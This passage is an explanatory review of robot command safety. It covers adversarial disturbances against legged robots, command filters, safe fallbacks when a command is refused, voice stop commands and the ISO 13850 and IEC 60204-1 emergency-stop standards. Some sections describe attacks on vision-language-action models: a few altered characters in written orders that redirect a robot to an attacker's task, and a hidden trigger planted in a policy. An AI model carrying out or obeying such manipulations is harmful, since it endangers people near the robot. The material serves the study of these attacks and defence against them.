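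An attacker might not have to tamper with the orientation sensor, because ANYmal's own estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor. However, the adversary chose errors to fit its commands, and natural errors would rarely combine with those commands so harmfully.

People did much worse than the program. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple a simulated robot running the simple policy, using joysticks to push it and change its commands. Only three succeeded, and the quickest of them needed 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for an adversarial program under similar restrictions. A stranger improvising with spoken commands is therefore unlikely to make a good walking robot fall, though software prepared in advance might. Neither result reduces the concern about the pan of oil, which takes no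 skill to exploit.

Adversarial tests can also improve a robot. Shi and colleagues retrained the tougher policy with a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. A new adversary then failed to make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and the robot followed its speed commands about as accurately as before. But with the simple policy, retraining against pushes from one side left a weakness on the other side, which the next adversary found.

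Adversarial training also seems to help two-legged robots. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) added random noise to a robot's speed commands. At the strongest noise level, the success rate was 12% for a policy without adversarial training and 73% for one with it. The second policy still failed in about a quarter of trials with random noise, and it could do considerably worse against commands chosen to make it fail. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoids, recommends attacking the policy during training only in states where it is vulnerable, because constant attacks in stable states make it overcautious.

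### Small changes of wording

A hostile agent can also change how a command is written. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, altered a few characters in written commands, which still read like the original task, and checked whether the robot completed a different task that they had chosen. Across nine models in the LIBERO simulations, the attack succeeded in 82.8% to 97.5% of the episodes in which the model could do both tasks when asked plainly. Similar changes also affected a real robot arm.

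The attacker chooses the altered text before the robot starts and can't react to what the robot does, so this attack is not fully state-aware. But the policy receives the same text each time it plans. A slightly different first movement puts the robot in a different position, where the altered text affects the next movement too. A test that compares only the first movements could miss most of the effect.

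The best defence in the study was to replace each order with the nearest one from a list of validated commands. For π0.5 on one set of tasks, this cut the attack success rate from 95.1% to 7.4% and kept 94.2% of the policy's normal success. Correcting the spelling cut the attack success rate only to 31.8%. VoiceGuard, the wheelchair-mounted arm's checking system, already converts requests into fixed sentences. Limiting orders to a validated list is worth doing on any robot with a limited set of tasks, but it doesn't protect the robot with the pan, because "open your hand" would be on the list.

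Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Not an Accident* that commands that are safe on their own can be unsafe in sequence, even with a collision-avoidance filter, so choosing each command from such a list is not enough either.

### Pulling an unusual command back

*GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid that compares each command with the robot's recent movements. The commands are target poses for the next 0.2 seconds, sent by either a planning program or an operator whose movements the robot copies. A spoken order would have to go through a planner first.

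The controller runs 50 times a second and uses no camera. Its filter works as follows:

1. From up to about 3.7 seconds of joint and balance readings and earlier commands, the controller predicts which commands are plausible next. The prediction consists of four groups of typical commands, each with a centre $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$.
2. When the next command arrives, the controller encodes it as a list $z$ of 64 numbers.
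3. The filter picks the group that the command most probably belongs to, taking into account how common and how spread out each group is.
4. It measures the distance $M$ from the command to the centre of that group, in units of the group's spread.
5. If $M$ is no greater than an allowed radius $R$, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter pulls it straight back toward the centre until its distance is $R$.

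The distance and the filtered command $z^{\star}$ are

$$M = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{64}\left(\frac{z_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2} \qquad\qquad z^{\star} = \mu + \min\left(1, \frac{R}{M}\right)(z-\mu)$$

For example, suppose the command were only a walking speed. The typical speed is 0.6 metres a second with a spread of 0.3, and the new command is 1.8. The new command is 1.2 above the typical speed, so $M = 1.2/0.3 = 4$. With a radius of 2, the filter halves the deviation, and the robot walks at 1.2 metres a second. Cheng and colleagues use a radius of 3, which would give 1.5 metres a second.

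### How well it worked

The researchers tested the whole controller in simulation on 136 implausible motions. Some required the robot's limbs to pass through its body, and others relied on a support that wasn't there, such as a chair. The robot avoided both falls and dangerous collisions in 83.1% of them, compared with 50.0% to 70.6% for three other controllers. When it started from a fallen position, it got up and resumed the commanded motion in 99.3% of trials, while the others did so in 0.7% to 5.9%.

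The filter contributed little to the second result, because the robot learned to get up from training episodes that began with it on the floor. When the researchers removed the predictions, the filter and this fall training together, survival on implausible commands fell to 64.7% and recovery to 9.6%. They didn't remove the filter alone in these tests. They directly compared the robot with and without the filter only on a simulated spinning kick. The robot fell without the filter, but with it made the turn and suppressed the destabilising part of the kick.

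Reducing the radius from 3 to 1 raised survival by only 2.2 percentage points but increased the average position error on normal motions from 76.6 to 123.3 millimetres. Above 3, normal accuracy changed little, while survival still depended on the radius. A radius of 3 therefore looks like a sensible compromise.

The filter's effect on ordinary commands is less clear. If the predicted spreads were accurate and the 64 numbers varied independently, a typical command would lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{64} = 8$, and the filter would alter nearly all ordinary commands. Since the robot still followed normal motions well, either the predicted spreads are too wide or these alterations do little harm. The paper doesn't report the share of ordinary commands that the filter alters, which would help show which explanation is right.

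### Plausible does not mean safe

A hostile agent can choose a command that is both typical and dangerous. A robot that carries things will often have received commands to lower and open its hand, so the filter may well let such a command through. Without a camera, the filter also can't detect that a toddler has walked under the pan. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their filter recognises unfamiliar behaviour rather than physical risk.

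This happens because the prediction is trained to match whichever command came next, whether or not the robot then fell. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found a related problem in programs that learned to predict a four-legged robot's movements from recordings that contained no falls. They predicted real falls within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The comparison is indirect because GigaBrain's training did include falls, but examples of what usually happens are a poor guide to what is dangerous.

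An earlier system for a four-legged robot with an arm came closer to measuring danger. In *CMP*, Cheng, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained an estimator on which commands ended in failure, and arranged the encoded commands with riskier ones further from the centre. For targets behind the robot, where it had little practice, the method raised survival from 4.7% to 46.9% at a radius of 2. At a radius of 1, survival rose to 82.5%, but the arm missed its targets by about a metre on average.

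On ordinary commands, the tighter radius also cut the survival rate of the robot with the arm from 94.7% to 84.2%, so pulling a command toward the centre does not always make the robot safer.

GigaBrain's filter also does not filter the first step after a start or reset, because it relies on a prediction from the previous step. A step lasts only 20 milliseconds, so this matters mainly if the robot restarts often. A designer could close this gap by having the robot ignore outside commands until it has made its first prediction.

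The altered command may also no longer do what the operator intended. If she jerks the robot's arm away from a child, the filter may weaken the movement because it is unusual. If the filter reduces a turn, the robot may walk into a door frame. The robot should at least tell the operator when it has changed her command, so that she can correct it.

### Altering, delaying or refusing

Altering a command is one of three ways to respond when the robot judges that following it now would be unsafe.

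| Response | What the operator gets | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter | A milder version at once | Speeds, distances and turning rates | The result may not be what she meant |
| Delay | The full command, later | Commands that are dangerous only briefly | The delay may itself do harm |
| Refuse | Nothing, so she has to ask again | Orders that are harmful in any state | The robot also rejects some real commands |

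If a robot is suddenly ordered to run, it can alter the command by speeding up gradually. Altering "Open your hand" doesn't help if the robot is holding a pan, because a half-open hand still drops it.

Delaying seems the best general response to state-aware commands, because by definition they are harmless in most other states. If the robot opens its hand only after it has put the pan down, the attacker gains nothing. But the operator may have given the command because her sleeve was caught in the gripper, and then a delay could hurt her. Delaying also depends on a check that can recognise the danger, as Cassie's classifier does for falls, and an attacker can look for moments when that check is wrong.

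Refusing is safest when the command would not be acceptable at any later time. Refusing an ordinary command inconveniences the operator more than delaying it would, and she has to guess when to try again.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Cheng and colleagues tested implausible motions but did not choose them to get past the filter. A convincing test would need an adversary that knows how the defence works, receives the robot's state and chooses both the command and when to send it. The adversary should have the same commands and speed limits as a real user. Testers should also try random commands within those limits, to measure how much difference the adversary's choice of command makes.

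The result should include the failure rate in the most dangerous states as well as the average. For the robot with the pan, it should count spills, drops and collisions as well as falls. The test should also include real operators' commands and count how many the defence altered, delayed or refused, because otherwise a robot that ignored everyone would get a perfect score.

After each fix, the testers should train a new adversary, since the old one may have learned to exploit only the weakness they just removed. If the new adversary finds nothing, weaknesses may still remain, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee finding them all. The testers should do most of this work in simulation, then run a smaller number of trials on a real robot in a harness. They can publish the failure rates and the fixes without publishing the commands that caused the failures.

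## Stopping or holding safely when a command is refused

A robot that refuses or delays a command still has to do something, and a bad fallback can do as much harm as the command would have. For example, the gate against meaningless commands would make an arm holding a full glass drop it.

Stopping may look like the obvious fallback. But "stop" is itself a command interruption, and its effect depends on the robot state:

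| What the robot is doing | Harmful way to stop | Better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a bottle | Open the gripper | Hold still with the gripper closed |
| Pouring tea | Freeze with the pot tilted | Tilt the pot back, then hold still |
| Gripping someone's sleeve | Hold still with the gripper closed | Open the gripper |
| Walking on two legs | Cut the power | Finish the step and come to a stand |

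The bottle and the sleeve need opposite responses from the gripper, so a robot that detects only contact can't determine which response to use.

### Taking over in the middle of a task

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tested what a robot does when it has to abandon a task already under way. They used the vision-language-action model OpenVLA-OFT and 11 simulated LIBERO tasks, such as putting a bottle on a rack or turning on a stove. For each task, they retrained the model not to do it while keeping its other skills.

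Tests of such a policy usually give it the prohibited order at the start of an episode. Liu and colleagues instead let the original policy begin the task, then handed control to the retrained one without changing the order. They tested an early handover, ten control steps after the gripper first began to close, and a later one, halfway between that point and the end of the task.

Refusal fine-tuning trains the arm to return to its starting position instead of doing the prohibited task. The resulting policy never turned on the stove when the order came at the start, but it turned it on in 97.5% of episodes after an early handover and in every episode after a later one.

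In the bottle task, the same policy never put the bottle on the rack after the later handover, but in 65% of episodes it dropped the bottle or made something else fall. A test that counted only completed tasks would have missed these falls and given the policy a perfect score.

The stove result probably occurred because the training examples for that task interrupted the robot before it touched the stove, so the policy was never trained to back out after contact.

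### Training a policy to hold still

The researchers' own method is State-Aware Fallback Imitation, or SAFI. It takes ordinary demonstrations of the prohibited task, keeps the camera images and the order, and replaces the recorded movements with a command to stay put. If an action chunk has $H$ steps, the new training target for every step $k$ is

$$\bar{A}_k = (h,\; g_1) \qquad k = 1, \dots, H$$

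where $h$ means "do not move or turn the hand" and $g_1$ is the gripper command at the first step of the original chunk. A gripper that was holding a bottle therefore stays closed. The policy practises these examples alongside normal demonstrations of the other tasks, with equal weight on each. The training took about 12 minutes per task.

The table compares SAFI with the other methods after a handover, in percent. The last column gives the average for normal starts, with the three groups of tasks weighted equally.

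| Method | What the training does | Completed the prohibited task | Physical incident | Completed other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | Nothing | 99.7 | 12.1 | 95.9 |
| Gradient ascent | Pushes the policy away from the demonstrated movements | 12.2 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | The same, with practice on other tasks | 11.7 | 27.5 | 40.4 |
| NPO-RT | A milder push, with practice on other tasks | 31.9 | 19.9 | 95.9 |
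| RMU | Disrupts internal signals for the prohibited task | 50.6 | 14.4 | 97.5 |
| VLA-Forget | Edits selected parts of the policy | 30.9 | 20.3 | 72.9 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | Returns the arm to its starting position | 11.6 | 4.1 | 87.8 |
| SAFI | Holds still | 1.3 | 0.0 | 94.6 |

A policy trained away from a task also needs to be trained to do something else, as the results for gradient ascent and gradient difference show. Both methods prevented most completions, but in nearly every episode the resulting policies sent the arm commands at the limit of what its controller accepts. In the tasks where the researchers tracked the held object, gradient difference left it an average of 72 centimetres from where it had been at the handover, compared with 3 centimetres for SAFI.

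An incident usually means that something fell more than 10 centimetres, so the incident rates include items that the robot correctly dropped into a basket. In the basket tasks, all of the original policy's incidents were correct drops like these. SAFI's incident rate of zero is still a good result, because there were no drops of any kind.

Liu and colleagues also tested which training examples matter. When the holding examples came only from before the gripper closed, the policy obeyed the prohibition from a normal start but completed the prohibited task in about 99% of episodes after a handover. When the same number of examples was spread over the whole task, that figure fell to 0.6%. Developers who want a robot to stop safely while carrying an object therefore need training examples in which it is carrying one.

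SAFI was also tested against a hidden attack that had trained the policy to move a particular box to a chosen part of the table whenever the box was in view. After a handover, SAFI never completed the attacker's task, and it held still as intended in 87.5% of episodes.

### When a simple hold is better

SAFI's hold sometimes fails over time, and the robot slowly carries out an order it should have kept refusing. When the prohibited task was moving a bowl onto a plate, the robot completed it in 27.5% of episodes within 220 control steps of the later handover, and in 37.5% within 440 steps. At 440 steps, the gripper was still touching the bowl in only 32.5% of episodes, though the researchers recorded no falls.

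A scripted hold, a short program that told the arm to stay where it was, did better. The arm never completed this task and was still holding the bowl at 440 steps in every episode. This is partly because Liu and colleagues included only tasks in which the scripted hold had already prevented completion and incidents. Even so, if a separate check has refused a command, the robot might as well run the scripted hold, which needs no training. SAFI is more useful when no separate check exists and the policy itself has to recognise the prohibited task.

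Neither kind of hold suits every situation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unstable object, or contact that has already begun, may call for a controlled movement such as putting the object down or backing away. A robot pouring tea has to tilt the pot back before a hold is useful. SAFI copies the gripper command from the demonstration, so if the demonstration opens the gripper at that moment, the holding example opens it too.

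All the results come from simulation, with one type of policy and one random training seed. A wet bottle can also slip in a real gripper, and the robot would then need to tighten its grip rather than keep its arm perfectly still.

### When a spoken "stop" outranks the plan

A fallback also has to start quickly. *HATS* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes four robot arms that one person operates. The operator moves two of the arms directly with hand-held copies of them. A language model plans the work of the other two, which pick things up, hold them and pour.

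Speech recognition runs continuously, and a spoken command always takes priority over the current plan. "Retry" makes an arm repeat a failed step. "Stop" halts both assistive arms, sends them back to their starting positions and deletes the remaining steps.

In tests where the arms were about to collide, the operator's voice commands prevented the collision 90% of the time. Without voice control, the arms failed every time. The only failure with voice control was due to a transcription error. One failure at a 90% success rate implies ten trials, so the true failure rate could be as high as 39%.

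Speech recognition also took 1.5 seconds, about seven times as long as VoiceGuard's detector on the device. Lin and colleagues sensibly keep a physical emergency stop as a last resort.

Giving speech priority over the plan seems right for this system, because the operator is watching and the arms can't collide with anything while they are still. But the rule also covers orders to move, so a remark misheard as "left arm, go home" would override the plan. Giving priority only to "stop" and "pause" would keep most of the benefit and make a misheard order to move less likely to interrupt good work.

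Returning to the starting position is a bigger problem. In one task, all four arms lift a small table with blocks stacked on it. A misheard "stop" would send two of the arms back to their starting position while the operator's two arms still held the table, and the blocks could fall. If someone's hand were caught behind an arm, a real "stop" could make the arm drag the hand along. It would be safer for "stop" to mean only "hold still", with a separate command for returning to the starting position.

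A robot also should not wait for a language model to plan its next move before stopping. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that halts and holds still before asking its language model what to do. On a real arm, the check that triggers the halt took 0.24 seconds on average, while the language model took 4.3 seconds to decide. At 25 centimetres a second, an arm would move 6 centimetres in the time the check takes and more than a metre in the time the language model takes.

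### What a needless stop costs

Designers usually make "stop" easier to trigger than any movement. They can work out in advance what a stop will do, whereas a misheard movement command might send the robot almost anywhere. A person in trouble may also manage only one shouted word. But a needless stop still has drawbacks, which depend on the robot's fallback behavior.

Suppose a robot receives ten real spoken stop commands a month. With a strict setting, it misses one of them and stops needlessly once a month. With a sensitive setting, it misses one real command every ten months but stops needlessly 30 times a month. A missed command counts as 200 points of harm, a fall as 100, and the time lost in a needless stop as 1.

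| What the robot does on "stop" | Cost of one needless stop | Strict setting, per month | Sensitive setting, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arm holds still | 1 | 201 | 50 |
| A two-legged robot cuts its power and falls | 101 | 301 | 3,050 |
| A two-legged robot tries to come to a stand | 4.6 | 205 | 158 |

The last row assumes that the robot falls in 3.6% of stops, the failure rate in Long and colleagues' simulated emergency stops. The totals exclude falls during stops that people requested, because the number of these falls is nearly the same with either setting.

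Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the missed stops a month with the strict and sensitive settings, $f_1$ and $f_2$ the needless ones, and $M$ the cost of a missed stop. The sensitive setting is better if a needless stop costs less than

$$\frac{(m_1-m_2)\,M}{f_2-f_1} = \frac{(1-0.1)\times 200}{30-1} \approx 6.2$$

A robot arm that holds still is well under this limit. A two-legged robot is just under it if it tries to stop and stand, but far over it if it cuts its power. Stopping more gently also reduces the harm when a false warning triggers the stop.

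The preceding numbers are invented, but *Tripwire* offers some evidence that frequent stopping can keep a robot from completing its task. Chen and colleagues simulated kitchens in which a person got in the robot's way. One version of their system froze whenever the person came within 60 centimetres, and another used a language model to decide what should interrupt the robot and what it should do next. The version that froze avoided touching the person in 86.0% of episodes, compared with 81.3% for the other. But it completed its task without contact in only 16.1% of episodes, compared with 38.7%.

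A bystander would probably still prefer the version that froze, but an owner whose robot rarely finishes a task may turn the rule off, which would remove the protection for everyone.

### What the standards require of an emergency stop

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets the general rules for emergency stops. A single human action must trigger the stop, which must work at all times and must not create new hazards. The stop must override everything else the machine is doing, except other protective functions such as freeing a trapped person.

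People should also be able to use an emergency stop without having to think about the consequences first. Many legged robots would have trouble meeting this rule because they may fall when stopped. Rainbow Robotics' advice to save the emergency button for real emergencies is honest, but following it requires a frightened person to consider whether the robot will fall on someone.

ISO 13850 also notes that some equipment, such as a magnet holding a workpiece, may have to keep running during a stop. A gripper holding a bottle does much the same job, so a designer has good reason to keep it powered.

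The electrical details are in another standard, IEC 60204-1 from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It defines three categories of stop:

| Category | Power to the motors | Effect on a two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | It falls |
| 1 | On until the robot has stopped, then off | It can come to a stand, but falls afterwards unless it sits or has support |
| 2 | Stays on | It can keep its balance |

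ISO lists only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, and leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment. A two-legged robot could meet category 1 by kneeling or sitting down before its power goes off, but this takes time and space and may be impossible on a staircase. Category 2 suits an ordinary refusal better because the robot can stay standing and keep hold of the bottle.

ISO 13850 defines an emergency stop device as a control that a person operates by hand. A spoken "stop" doesn't count, so a robot that responds perfectly to it still needs a button.

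Both standards are in force but may be revised. ISO began a periodic review of ISO 13850 in October 2025 and now lists the standard at the stage for circulating the results. The machinery standards collection that IEC (2026) published in July still contains the 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1, with a 2021 amendment. IEC's catalogue page for the 2005 edition gave April 2028 as the forecast date for the next edition.

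### A standard for robots that have to balance

Neither standard was written with balancing robots in mind, and the standards for particular kinds of robot leave a gap. According to a proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the rules for driverless trucks exclude robots that balance actively, those for industrial robots don't cover the risks of moving around, and those for service robots don't cover industrial sites.

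ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap, but ISO still lists it as a committee draft, at the stage where committee members begin to comment. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline, which would put publication in about mid-2028.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, could require a balancing robot to reach a stable posture before an emergency stop cuts its power. The proposal describes it as a standard for a particular type of machine, and such standards override ISO 13850, the general emergency-stop standard, where the two differ. The public summary doesn't state whether the draft includes this requirement.

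The draft will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home or a hospital corridor. It also leaves out hazards from dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. A manufacturer of household robots could still use the draft's stopping rules, but would have to add rules for working near children and handling pans of hot oil.

### Why restarting needs its own command

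Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it. No start command may work before the reset, and the reset itself must not start the machine. Restarting therefore takes two separate actions, a reset and then a start command.

Someone who has just stopped a robot may still have a hand in its gripper or be kneeling to pick up broken glass. If releasing the stop button restarted the arm, a colleague who released it while tidying up could injure them. Requiring a separate step to restart the arm gives people time to look, and ISO requires the machine's instructions to include an inspection before the reset.

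The extra step also guards against mishearing when a robot listens all the time. A misheard "start" sets the robot moving just when someone is likely to be close to it, whereas a misheard "stop" usually wastes only a minute. The robot should therefore require much stronger evidence for "start" than for "stop", which is another reason to use a button rather than a word such as "OKAY".

Deleting the old plan, as HATS does, also helps. If the robot resumed its remaining steps, it might reach for a glass that someone had moved during the stop. Giving a new command makes the operator consider what she wants now, and the robot can plan from the current scene.

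An arm may sag while its motors are off, so the controller should set its targets to the measured joint positions before power returns. Otherwise the arm could jerk back toward its old target.

An automatic restart can be reasonable after a short protective pause. In one trial of *Tripwire* on a real robot arm, the arm stopped when a hand reached toward it and continued once its cameras had detected no hand for two seconds. Over 40 trials in which a person blocked the arm or moved the object, the system completed 25 tasks without touching the person, compared with 5 for a version that consulted its language model only between actions.

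The person in those trials was one of the researchers, who knew what the robot was likely to do. Someone whose sleeve is caught where the cameras can't see it could be hurt when the arm starts again. If a person pressed the emergency button, the robot should wait for a person to restart it, even if the scene looks clear on camera.
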